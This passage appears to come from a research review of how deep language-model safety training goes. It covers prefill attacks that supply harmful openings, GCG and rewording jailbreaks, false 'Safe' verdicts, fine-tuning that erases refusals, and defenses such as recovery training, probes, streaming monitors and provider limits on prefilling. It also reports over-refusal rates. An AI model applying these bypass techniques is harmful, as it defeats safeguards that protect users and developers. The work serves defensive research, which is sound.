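| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Original | 59.9 | 10.0 | 30.0 |
| | Instructions only | 66.3 | 8.0 | 33.8 |
| | Instructions and training | 90.4 | 20.4 | 54.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Original | 46.1 | 7.2 | 15.6 |
| | Instructions only | 71.8 | 14.8 | 37.9 |
| | Instructions and training | 93.4 | 26.4 | 56.8 |

The gains are large, but the paper understates the drawback by calling it modest. After training, both models refused more than half of XSB's harmless requests. This is probably because the harmless training conversations were ordinary ones, so training included few requests that only sound dangerous.

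To test whether the decision affects the reply, the researchers replaced the model's assessment and decision on 104 attack prompts and had it write only the reply. In models that had the instructions but no training, forcing REFUSE made every reply safe, while forcing COMPLY made the replies much less safe.

When the researchers forced the COMPLY label, the trained models stayed far safer than the untrained ones, and the trained Llama was about as safe as when it made its own decisions. The reward depended on the decision, but the training also applied to the tokens of the reply, so the models could learn to refuse even after the wrong label.

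The decision line seems essential to the method. When the researchers trained Llama to write an assessment and a reply with no decision between them, safety fell on all five sets of attacks, and on attacks written by people it fell below the original model's. Leaving out the assessment but keeping the decision reduced safety much less.

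## Answers that turn harmful after the opening, and training models to recover

An opening changes the probabilities of later tokens, but the model still chooses each one from its whole vocabulary, so a long answer has many points where it could turn harmful. If a refusal had a 1 in 10,000 chance of turning harmful at each token, the chance of it turning harmful at some point in 300 tokens would be 1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰, or about 3%.

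A language model tends to continue in a way that is consistent with what it has already written. This keeps most refusals from turning into harmful answers, but it also makes a model that has begun a harmful answer likely to continue it. The model's safety therefore depends partly on whether it can stop midway through a harmful answer.

### Refusal at different depths

When Qi and colleagues supplied assistants with the beginnings of harmful answers, the rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50%, with most of the rise coming in the first few tokens. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the rate was 42.1% with five harmful tokens, 51.5% with ten, 56.1% with 20 and 57.0% with 40. A harmful beginning of only a few words was therefore enough to undo much of the model's safety training. The rate leveled off well below 100%, perhaps partly because they used a strict threshold for harm.

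In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested newer models much further into harmful answers. They supplied up to the first 2,500 tokens of answers that averaged more than 3,500 tokens, then checked whether the model refused within the next 50 tokens. With no harmful text supplied, most models refused nearly all of AdvBench's requests. After 25 harmful tokens, refusal rates fell below 10%, including for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. The refusal rate of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 fell more slowly, but it was below 25% after 100 tokens and between 0 and 15% at greater depths on four sets of requests.

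The two studies measured different things. Zhang and colleagues searched for stock refusal phrases, so an answer that trailed off or changed the subject didn't count as a refusal. A refusal rate of 10% therefore doesn't mean that 90% of the answers were harmful. Both models date from 2025, and later versions may behave differently.

An answer that begins with a refusal can also turn harmful. Lyu and colleagues found that harmful text after a long refusal can redirect the rest of the answer. Kazdan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *No, of course I can!*, found that further training can make a model open with a refusal and then not refuse. The low P(harm | x, s) after a refusal opening is thus learned, and later training can change it. A developer who checks only how often a model opens with "I cannot" would miss this change.

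### Training on refusals that begin late

People don't write answers that start harmfully and then refuse, so Qi and colleagues constructed some. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further as follows:

1. Collect 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal.
2. Choose a number k. Half the time k is zero, and otherwise it is a random whole number from 1 to 100.
3. Place the first k tokens of the harmful answer after the request, and train the model to continue with the refusal.
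4. Mix in ordinary requests with the model's original answers, so that its other behavior changes little.

In one such example, the answer gives the first step of a set of instructions and then breaks off with "I cannot fulfill your request." Qi and colleagues acknowledge that the result isn't coherent language. The training loss covers only the refusal, so the model doesn't learn to write the harmful tokens before it.

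The table shows the percentage of harmful answers before and after this training. GCG is a jailbreak that adds a computer-generated string to the request.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 5 harmful tokens in place | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| 10 harmful tokens in place | 51.5 | 2.9 |
| 20 harmful tokens in place | 56.1 | 3.4 |
| 40 harmful tokens in place | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| GCG, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5 | 18.4 |
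| GCG, AdvBench requests | 65.6 | 19.0 |
| Varied sampling settings, HEx-PHI requests | 54.9 | 11.3 |
| Varied sampling settings, MaliciousInstruct requests | 84.3 | 1.0 |

The model seems to have learned to stop in general, not just at particular depths. A harmful beginning of five tokens or fewer appears in only 2.5% of the safety examples, or about 6 of 256 in one pass through the data, yet the rate at that depth fell as sharply as at the others. It is also very unlikely that GPT-4, the judge, was marking answers as harmful merely because of the supplied text, since the rate dropped to 4.5% with 40 harmful tokens still in place.

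Training also raised the model's KL divergence from the base model at later positions in harmful answers, as Qi and colleagues intended. The trained model performed only slightly worse in ordinary use. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

Later tests found three weaknesses, one of which is that the trained models often fail to recover late in a harmful answer. Zhang and colleagues tested a version of Gemma-2-9B trained in this way, and after 500 harmful tokens it refused between 47% and 61% of the time, depending on the set of requests. They conclude that the training merely moves the point of failure further into the answer. That seems a little harsh, because the original Gemma almost never refused at that depth and the training examples stopped at 100 tokens. But the trained model still failed to stop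 about half the time, so it is far from secure.

The training also gave Gemma little protection against jailbreaks that reword the request. In tests with 50 AdvBench requests, GCG's success rate fell from 56% to 18%, but the success rates of three rewording jailbreaks went from 92% to 94%, from 70% to 60% and from 88% to 78%. Llama-2 improved much more, and the average success rate across all four jailbreaks fell from 47% to 12%. Perhaps Gemma didn't detect that the reworded requests were harmful, in which case training it to stop would help little.

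Finally, ordinary fine-tuning can undo recovery training. After 50 steps of training on harmless instructions, Gemma's refusal rate at a depth of 100 tokens fell from 90% to 10%. Qi and colleagues had reported that their recovery-trained Llama-2 lost less safety than the original model when they fine-tuned both on harmless data. Both findings could be true, since a model may lose its ability to stop partway through an answer while still refusing at the beginning. Zhang and colleagues point to a conflict, since ordinary examples reward a model for continuing smoothly and recovery examples reward it for breaking off.

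### Training on the worst of several unfinished answers

Qi and colleagues always put the harmful text at the start of the answer. Lyu and colleagues argue that a model should be able to recover wherever harmful text appears, so training should not target depth alone. Their method resembles adversarial training, which repeatedly finds the inputs a model handles worst and trains the model on them.

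For each harmful request, they prepare 32 unfinished answers in which a refusal has given way to harmful text at different points. They give each one a score:

margin = average log-probability of the next harmful tokens − average log-probability of the likeliest stock refusal

The second term uses whichever of four short refusals is most probable under the model at that point. A high margin means that the model strongly favors continuing the harmful text over refusing. Suppose one unfinished answer has averages of −0.5 for the harmful text and −3.0 for the refusal, and another has −1.2 and −0.9. Their margins are 2.5 and −0.3, so the model is trained on the first to write the refusal from that point. The scores depend on the current model, so the selection can change during training.

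Lyu and colleagues compared this method with training on ordinary refusals and with a version of Qi and colleagues' method that always used 50 harmful tokens. The harmfulness rates for Llama-2-7B-Chat, by length of the harmful text, were as follows, in percent:

| Position of the harmful text | Training | 25 tokens | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the answer | Ordinary refusals | 75.3 | 80.4 | 84.3 |
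| | Recovery from harmful beginnings | 3.8 | 9.0 | 20.9 |
| | Recovery from the worst unfinished answer | 6.5 | 11.0 | 21.2 |
| After part of a refusal | Ordinary refusals | 76.6 | 80.4 | 85.8 |
| | Recovery from harmful beginnings | 18.4 | 22.3 | 34.3 |
| | Recovery from the worst unfinished answer | 2.7 | 3.4 | 5.9 |

Each method worked best in the situation it targeted. Training to recover from harmful beginnings also helped somewhat when the harmful text came later, cutting the rate of harmful answers from about 80% to 22% at 50 tokens. The worst-case method carried over better to the other situation. When the answer began harmfully, it was nearly as good as the other method on Llama-2 but clearly worse on Gemma-2-9B, where the rates were 13.8% compared with 7.1% after 25 tokens and 29.2% compared with 22.6% after 100.

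When the harmful text opened the answer, both methods weakened as it grew longer than the 50 tokens used in training. The worst-case method held up much better when part of a refusal came before the harmful text. This may be because the model is trained to write the same refusal whose first part is already in its text, so it may learn partly to copy. It has no refusal to copy when the answer is harmful from its first word. Lyu and colleagues could test this explanation by training the model to recover with a differently worded refusal.

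The method also reduced the success of ordinary jailbreaks. GCG's success rate on 200 requests fell from 34.5% to 2.5%, and PAIR's fell from 7.5% to 1.0%. But this comparison was with the original Llama-2-7B-Chat, which had no further safety training, so the improvement might have come from the extra training on refusals rather than from choosing the worst cases.

### Ordering the examples from easy to hard

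Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, try to deepen safety training without adding refusals that begin partway through an answer. They keep DPO, with its pairs of safe and unsafe answers, and change the order of the pairs:

1. Have the untrained model answer each request, and measure how similar its answer is to the safe answer and to the unsafe one. The pair is easy if the model's answer is already closer to the safe one.
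2. Sort the pairs by difficulty and divide them into three stages.
3. Within each stage, start with the easiest pairs and gradually admit harder ones.
4. After each stage, use the newly trained model as the reference for the next.

The reference matters because DPO rewards a model for favoring the safe answer more strongly than the reference model does. Let m be this difference, measured in log-probability. The gradient is multiplied by 1 − σ(βm), where σ is the logistic function and β is 0.1 in these experiments. At the start, m is 0 and the factor is 0.5. When m reaches 30, the factor is about 0.05 and training has nearly stopped. Replacing the reference returns m to 0 and the factor to 0.5.

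To measure depth, Kumar and colleagues took 200 unsafe answers and compared the probability of each token before and after training:

suppression = ln p(token before training) − ln p(token after training)

Suppression is the natural log of the factor by which a token's probability falls, so a drop from 0.5 to 0.05 is a suppression of ln 10, or about 2.3. Over positions 20 to 100, suppression averaged 3.3 with standard DPO, which corresponds to a token becoming about 27 times less likely. With the curriculum, it averaged 9.0, or about 8,100 times less likely.

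These numbers don't directly measure safety. An average suppression of 3.3 over 81 tokens makes the exact passage less likely by a factor of about 10¹¹⁶, so even standard DPO made it practically impossible. But a model can still write a harmful answer in different words, and models trained with standard DPO gave harmful answers 34 to 60% of the time after a harmful beginning.

The harm rates themselves are better evidence. Averaged over three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, the success rates of attacks that supply a harmful beginning were:

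| Training | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| None | 86.3% |
| Standard DPO | 45.3% |
| Easy to hard, one stage, fixed reference | 40.8% |
| Gradually widening pool, one stage, fixed reference | 33.2% |
| Three stages with a new reference each time, random order within stages | 34.9% |
| Full curriculum | 22.6% |

Renewing the reference could by itself explain much of the extra suppression, since each new stage pushes the model further from the unsafe answers. But it can't explain all of the improvement in safety, because the three-stage version with random order within each stage was much less safe than the full curriculum.

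Kumar and colleagues started from models whose safety training had been removed, so these rates aren't comparable with those for Llama-2-7B-Chat. They also applied the curriculum to the original assistants, which already gave few harmful answers to the benchmark requests. It left their safety unchanged or improved it slightly, so it may be more useful to a developer training a new assistant than to one improving an existing one. The curriculum had few side effects, as models trained with it refused almost no harmless requests on XSTest and their scores on two tests of general ability changed by about 3 points at most.

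### Reopening the assistant's turn in mid-answer

Zhang and colleagues leave the model unchanged and alter the text it reads while it answers. Chat software marks the start of every assistant turn with a few fixed tokens, called the assistant header. In safety training, refusals come directly after this header, so the model learns to refuse or comply at that point. If the software inserts the header again partway through an answer, the model returns to that point, but its context now includes the harmful text as well as the request. Ending a reasoning model's reasoning early had a similar effect.

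The simpler version of the method works as follows:

1. At regular intervals, for example every 100 tokens, make a copy of the unfinished answer and add the header to it.
2. Let the model write up to 20 more tokens on the copy.
3. If they contain a refusal, end the answer there and show the refusal. If they don't, discard the copy and continue the original answer.

Zhang and colleagues could only use Claude Sonnet 4 through Anthropic's interface, so they approximated the method by opening a second assistant turn after the harmful text. The model's refusal rate rose to at least 90% at every depth they tested.

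In the other version, which generates no extra text, a classifier reads the model's internal state at the inserted header and stops the answer if the state looks harmful. The classifier is linear, meaning it only computes a weighted sum of the numbers in that state and checks whether the result exceeds a threshold. Zhang and colleagues trained it on 30,000 conversations, taking a reading every 25 tokens up to the 500th, for 600,000 readings in all. It classified more than 99.5% of new readings correctly. A classifier that read the state at the latest word of the answer did substantially worse.

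The model's internal states for harmful and harmless conversations overlapped considerably at the very start of an answer and separated as the answer grew longer. We would expect this if the states reflect how harmful the text is so far, because a disguised request may look harmless until the answer makes its purpose clear.

The table shows how often Gemma-2-9B refused, or the classifier stopped it, after 500 harmful tokens (in percent):

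| Method | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | HEx-PHI | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.4 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| Recovery training | 58.1 | 56.0 | 47.0 | 61.3 |
| Header inserted, model continues | 90.8 | 85.0 | 79.2 | 93.6 |
| Header inserted, classifier reads | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 100.0 |

The classifier's detection rate stayed close to 100% at depths of up to 2,500 tokens in all the models where Zhang and colleagues could use it. Letting the model continue after the header worked less well in models with weaker safety training. In DeepSeek's 7B reasoning model, the classifier almost always detected harm, so the model's internal state evidently contained that information, but the header often failed to produce a refusal.

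Zhang and colleagues say the classifier detects the model's own assessment of harm. The results with the simpler version support this, because in that version the model itself produces the refusal. The classifier's near-perfect scores are harder to interpret, because it could have learned in part to recognize one model's writing style. Its harmful training texts and the harmful answers in the depth tests all came from a GPT model whose safety training the researchers had undone, while its harmless training texts came from other sources.

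The jailbreak results reduce this concern because the tested model wrote the harmful text itself. With the classifier, the average success rate of four jailbreaks on AdvBench requests fell from 76.5% to 2.0% for Gemma and from 95.0% to 5.0% for Qwen2.5-7B. When Qwen was allowed to continue after the header, its rate was still 31.5%.

The results after fine-tuning are more mixed than Zhang and colleagues suggest in their summary. After 1,000 steps of training on harmless instructions, Gemma with the classifier still stopped more than 99% of answers that already contained 100 harmful tokens. But AutoDAN, one of the rewording jailbreaks, succeeded 50% of the time after 500 steps, compared with 2% before fine-tuning. Retraining the classifier after each round of fine-tuning might help, since it is small and takes little compute to train.

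On XSTest's safe requests, the reported over-refusal rate is 0.4% for the classifier and 6.2% for letting the model continue, but the original Gemma already refused 14.0%. Both versions can only add refusals, so the lower figures must count only the additional stops, and users would still see at least 14.0% of these requests refused. Asking the model whether its text so far was harmful stopped 95 to 99% of the harmful answers, but it also flagged 20.6% of XSTest's safe requests.

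Both versions let some harmful text through before a check catches it. With a check every 100 tokens, that could be a paragraph. They also work only where the developer runs the software, because someone who runs an open model on their own computer can leave the checks out.

### Probability and rank

*Matching Ranks Over Probability Yields Truly Deep Safety Alignment* disputes that recovery training makes a model's safety deep. It argues that harmful tokens still rank high among the model's candidates for the next token, even when their probabilities are small.

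An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that a harmful answer has reached the end of a sentence and that only three tokens could come next. "Then" and "Next" would continue the harmful text, and "I" would begin a refusal:

| Token | Before recovery training | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| Then | 0.60 (rank 1) | 0.02 (rank 2) |
| Next | 0.30 (rank 2) | 0.01 (rank 3) |
| I | 0.10 (rank 3) | 0.97 (rank 1) |

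"Then" has become 30 times less likely, a suppression of 3.4 on Kumar and colleagues' scale, but it has dropped only one place in rank. In a real vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, it could still rank second after a suppression of 9.0 if the refusal token took nearly all the probability. Suppression and KL divergence both measure changes in probability, so neither can settle a dispute about rank.

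Recovery training might leave token ranks unchanged because of the softmax gradient. Once the probability of "Then" has fallen to 0.02, each step of training on the refusal hardly lowers the token's score. The loss is almost zero by then, although the harmful token is still the second most likely.

Whether this matters depends on how the software chooses tokens. With greedy decoding, the model in the example always refuses, and with ordinary sampling it refuses 97% of the time. A developer who wants more varied text might raise the temperature to 2, which replaces each probability with its square root and then rescales. The chance of continuing the harmful text would then rise from 3% to about 20%, although the tokens would keep the same ranks.

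When Qi and colleagues varied the sampling settings, their recovery-trained model gave harmful answers to 11.3% of HEx-PHI requests, compared with 54.9% before training. Making harmful continuations less probable therefore still gave protection when the settings changed. But 11.3% is more than twice the rate when answers began with 40 harmful tokens, which fits the argument that the model can still produce harmful continuations. The two tests differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

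Training can also act on token scores directly. Bach and colleagues adapted for training their method of lowering the scores of tokens that the base model favors. In harmful contexts, they penalize the model by a constant times the square of such a token's score, which pushes high scores down. The model also learns from a "teacher" whose scores are 1.2 times the assistant's minus 0.2 times the base model's. Like SafeDecoding, this teacher exaggerates the changes that safety training had already made. They report that attack success rates fell by 48 to 98% across Llama and Qwen models.

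Unlike the loss on a refusal token, this penalty doesn't fade just because a harmful token's probability has become small, so it could keep lowering the token's rank. However, it applies only to tokens that the base model favors more than the assistant does, and those were mostly punctuation and formatting. It would lower a harmful word's rank only if that word was among them.

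## Safety measures that do not depend on the opening

Recovery training and checks during generation help when someone has supplied a harmful beginning for the model's response. A company that runs a model on its own servers can also reject such a beginning.

### Who may write the start of an answer

For years, Anthropic encouraged customers to write the opening words of Claude's responses, a technique called prefilling. In 2025, its developer guide still recommended this for skipping preambles, enforcing formats such as JSON and keeping a character consistent in role-play. Prefilling didn't work with extended thinking, the mode in which Claude reasons before answering.

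Anthropic changed its policy on supplied openings with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. According to its *Prompting best practices*, the Claude 4.6 models, Claude Mythos Preview and later models return an error if a request ends with a partly written answer. Earlier models still accept one. Anthropic says newer models are capable enough, and follow instructions well enough, that most uses of supplied openings are unnecessary. It doesn't mention jailbreaks as a reason, but the guide lists steering around "unnecessary refusals" among the old uses, so customers had evidently found that a supplied opening could get past a refusal.

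Under the new rule, the model generates its own opening s, so the probability of that opening, P(s | x), falls from 1 to whatever value training gave it. Suppose a model begins its answer to a harmful request with "Sure, here is" once in 10,000 attempts, and 60% of those answers turn harmful. A customer who could supply those words would get a harmful answer 60% of the time. If the model has to generate them itself, this opening would lead to harm in 0.006% of attempts. The rule doesn't change P(harm | x, s), so a jailbreak that gets the model to write "Sure, here is" by itself would work as well as before.

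Customers can still write assistant messages elsewhere in the conversation. Anthropic advises customers who want to resume an interrupted answer to quote its last words in a new user message and ask Claude to continue, so that Claude starts a new turn. This may be safer than continuing the answer directly, because Claude Sonnet 4 refused much more often when Zhang and colleagues opened a second assistant turn after harmful text.

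A similar restriction now covers some of Claude's reasoning. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* describe a check introduced with Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026. When a customer sends the model's earlier reasoning back to it, the software checks whether anything before that reasoning has changed. For accounts created since August 31, a change causes an error by default. This makes it harder to place genuine reasoning after an altered request.

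These rules also prevent customers from starting a newer Claude model's answer with a safety sentence, and outside researchers can't use the ordinary interface to measure how the model continues a harmful opening. Anyone who runs an open model can still write any opening.

### Scoring what an answer contains

For some risky questions, an answer can be both harmless and more useful than a refusal. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI, August 2025) describes training that scores the content of the whole answer without requiring a choice between refusing and complying. *Beyond Safe Data* groups this work with methods that use reinforcement learning and safety-related rewards to make models' continuations safe.

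A simple invented reward shows what this could do to refusal openings. Suppose a judge scores safety and helpfulness from 0 to 1, and the reward is the product of the two. A user asks which cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed:

| Answer | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Which products to keep apart, and what to do after an accident | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
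| How to produce a dangerous amount of gas | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "I'm sorry, but I can't", then the same instructions | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |

This reward gives no credit for an apology by itself. The best answer could begin in almost any style, so training would do little to make "I'm sorry" the usual first words. A model trained this way might still use a stock refusal when it has nothing safe and useful to offer. But defenses that look for a model's typical refusal opening, as D-STT does, would probably find a less consistent one.

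Scoring the whole answer doesn't necessarily teach a model to recover from a harmful opening, because a model rarely writes one during reinforcement learning, as Qi and colleagues pointed out.

### Reading the answer as it is written

A second program can watch the model's output. Most moderation programs judge a complete answer, so the provider must either hold the answer back until it is finished or show it and perhaps withdraw it later. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) describes the Streaming Content Monitor, which checks each token as it appears and can stop an answer partway.

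To train it, the researchers built a dataset of about 29,000 requests and answers, with a label for every word. A language model first decided which sentences were harmful. The researchers then labeled the nouns, verbs, adjectives and other content words in those sentences as harmful, and all other words as harmless. They had tried asking a strong language model to pick out the harmful words, but found the results unreliable.

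During training, one part of the monitor scores each token and another scores the complete answer. A third term in the loss ties the two together:

loss = −ln(1 − a + a × m)

Here a is the probability that the whole answer is harmful, and m is the highest score of any token. When a is 0.9, raising m from 0.1 to 0.9 reduces this loss from 1.66 to 0.09. The term therefore trains the monitor to flag at least one token as harmful in an answer that it rates as harmful overall. The part that scores complete answers is dropped after training because it can't give a score until the answer is finished.

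The monitor stops an answer once it has flagged k tokens, where the provider chooses k. Suppose it wrongly flags one harmless token in 1,000, and these errors are independent. It would then stop about 26% of harmless 300-token answers with k = 1, and about 0.4% with k = 3. Real errors probably cluster on sensitive topics, so the improvement would be smaller. A higher k also lets more harmful text through.

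Li and colleagues report a macro F1 score above 0.95 after the monitor has seen 18% of an answer's tokens on average. F1 combines two measures. Precision is the share of flagged answers that really are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful answers that the monitor flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. On this dataset, OpenAI's moderation service had a precision of 99.85% but a recall of 52.53%, so its F1 for harmful answers was only 0.69. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 for harmful answers and the F1 for harmless ones.

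About 44% of the answers in the dataset are harmful, and on that mix a score of 0.95 corresponds to an error rate of roughly 5% for each kind of answer. If only 100 answers in 100,000 were harmful, the same error rates would mean catching 95 of them and stopping about 5,000 harmless answers. A provider would need a much lower false alarm rate, which would probably mean missing more harmful answers.

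The 18% figure presumably covers only the answers that the monitor stops, since it has to read harmless answers to the end. Harmful answers in the dataset average about 416 words, so 18% is roughly 75 words. Stopping there blocks most of an answer, but it is far beyond the first few tokens, where safety training has most of its effect. A user watching the text appear could already have read a paragraph.

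Detection at that point isn't surprising. About a third of the words in harmful answers are labeled harmful, and they are spread fairly evenly, so the first 75 words would contain about 25 of them.

The monitor may also get much of its information from the request and the opening. It reads the request, and nearly all the harmful answers respond to harmful requests. Judging by the dataset's counts, flagging every answer to a harmful request would give a macro F1 of about 0.78. Many of the harmless answers to harmful requests are probably refusals, which the monitor could recognize from "I'm sorry". A harder test would use answers that open with a refusal and turn harmful later, or that begin by agreeing to help and stay safe.

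Training on unfinished answers matters because a moderator trained on complete answers makes different mistakes on unfinished ones. When Li and colleagues ran one such moderator, the text classifier ModernBERT, on answers still being written, it caught slightly more of the harmful ones, but its false alarm rate rose from 3.1% to 9.3%.

### Safety verdicts throughout the training text

A model can also learn to monitor itself. *Beyond Safe Data* does this during pretraining, the stage that produces a base model, as follows:

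1. Split each document into segments of at most 100 words, without breaking sentences where possible.
2. Have a small classifier judge each segment, and insert "Safe" or "Unsafe" after it, with a category of harm if it is unsafe.
3. After an "Unsafe" verdict, add the token that ends a text, so the model learns to stop there.
4. Fine-tune the model on conversations with the same verdicts, including one about the request at the very start of each answer.

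The model opens with a short verdict on safety and writes a new one about every 100 words. If someone replaces the first verdict, the next one can still stop the answer.

The main experiment used a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens of educational web text. The researchers supplied the first 20 characters of a harmful answer to each HEx-PHI request, and also attacked the model with GCG. The table shows the percentage of answers that GPT-5.4-mini judged to be complying with the harmful request:

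| Where the model learned to write verdicts | Supplied harmful opening | GCG, AdvBench | GCG, DirectHarm4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 64.2 | 35.7 | 21.2 |
| Pretraining only | 65.5 | 60.2 | 22.4 |
| Fine-tuning only | 17.7 | 7.4 | 4.9 |
| Both | 7.5 | 1.6 | 2.9 |

Fine-tuning alone accounted for most of the improvement. Including verdicts in pretraining had no benefit by itself, but when the opening was supplied, it more than halved the harm that remained after fine-tuning. In one published example, the model was given part of a list of tools for breaking into a car. It continued the list for a few words, then wrote an "Unsafe" verdict and stopped.

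The two versions that learned verdicts in fine-tuning differed mainly in how well they recognized harm. Adding verdicts to pretraining as well raised the share of unsafe responses that the model identified from 80.4% to 91.2%, while precision fell from 97.8% to 94.9%. The advantage over fine-tuning alone persisted in models from 135 million to 4 billion parameters, but fine-tuning alone improved quickly with size, so the benefit of starting in pretraining might be smaller in a much larger model.

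Someone could undermine self-monitoring by supplying a false verdict. The researchers tested this with invented drugs and symptoms, treating questions about which drug causes a dangerous symptom as harmful requests. They started the answer with "Safe" and let the model continue. A model that had learned verdicts only in fine-tuning gave the harmful information 44.2% of the time, compared with 7.6% for one that had also seen them in pretraining. When each drug acted through an intermediate step, the rates were 64.2% and 16.8%.

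The same artificial world shows why removing harmful text from the training data may not be enough. The researchers deleted every sentence that went from a dangerous symptom to the drug that causes it, but kept sentences such as "drug B leads to heart failure". The model could reverse these facts, and it answered 30.6% of harmful requests when given the start of an answer. Deleting every mention of dangerous symptoms almost eliminated harmful answers, but accuracy on harmless questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%. These models were tiny and the facts were simple, so the percentages don't carry over to real assistants. But real models also learn facts that are useful for both safety and harm, such as which medicines interact badly.

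The protection against fine-tuning attacks depends partly on the opening. The researchers assume that a provider controls the model, mixes about 30 safety examples into each customer's training data and starts every answer with the marker that begins a verdict. Under those conditions, the model gave harmful answers to 7.0% of requests after fine-tuning on harmful examples. Without the extra examples and the marker, the rate was 79.5%. After fine-tuning on harmless math problems, the rate was zero with both measures and 20.8% without them.

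### An assistant's values in the training text

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) insert a different kind of comment to teach the model the future assistant's character from the first token of pretraining. They call this character a persona, meaning the traits, values and style that stay the same across one speaker's texts.

They annotate about 10% of the training documents. Half of the annotated text is harmful and half is harmless. At a random point in each annotated document, they insert a marker for the assistant and a first-person comment on the text so far, averaging 53 tokens. The comments apply and cite articles of a written constitution that lists values such as honesty and dignity. They then fine-tune the model on 300,000 conversations in which the assistant answers in the same voice.

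Minder, Jiao and colleagues first described the method in a post, with early results from a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens. Attacks from five sets succeeded 1.7% of the time on average, 63% less often than against a comparable model without the comments. The comparison model's rate was therefore about 4.6%, a difference of only about 3 percentage points. In August 2026, the researchers directed readers to a full paper, which adds a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens. The paper is still a preprint, and the larger model is small by current standards.

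The paper changes some of the earlier post's conclusions. The post reported that comments throughout pretraining protected better against jailbreaks than the same comments at the end of pretraining. In the paper, adding them only at the end worked as well or slightly better at both sizes. The paper uses eight sets of attacks and counts an attack as successful if any of five answers is harmful. The post also found that all protection disappeared if fine-tuning used a different assistant marker, but in the paper the choice of marker had only a small effect.

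Early comments did affect choices in moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, an AI must decide whether to report fabricated results from a trial of a life-saving drug. Minder and colleagues measured how often each model preferred the risky option. The 3-billion-parameter model given comments from the start did 18 percentage points better than one given none and 19 points better than one given them late. At the smaller size, the gains were only about 2 and 4 points.

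This advantage appeared only when the fine-tuning conversations matched the voice of the comments. The researchers also removed every conversation that cited a particular article of the constitution. The finished model still cited that article, at 21% of its usual rate on average, so some of what it learned in pretraining carried over to its behavior as an assistant.

The models' resistance to jailbreaks remained fragile. Removing a model's refusal direction or changing the assistant marker at test time broke refusals in every version, most of all in the models trained with comments. Further training on chemistry lessons raised the success rate of one set of harmful requests from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Adding 3,000 safety examples to the 60,000 lessons brought it back to about 2%. On moral dilemmas, the models trained with comments kept their lead through all these changes except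 the added safety examples, which raised the other models' scores too.

Minder and colleagues conclude that values lie deeper in the model than refusals do, but their tests of values only compare the probabilities of ready-made options. They chose this method because small models often hedge or refuse when they write freely. After the chemistry training, the models could no longer reliably answer with a single letter, so the researchers supplied the opening "The best course of action is option" and measured what came next. A model that gives the right option a higher probability after those words might still write something harmful in an answer of its own. Also, none of the eight sets of attacks supplied the start of a harmful answer.
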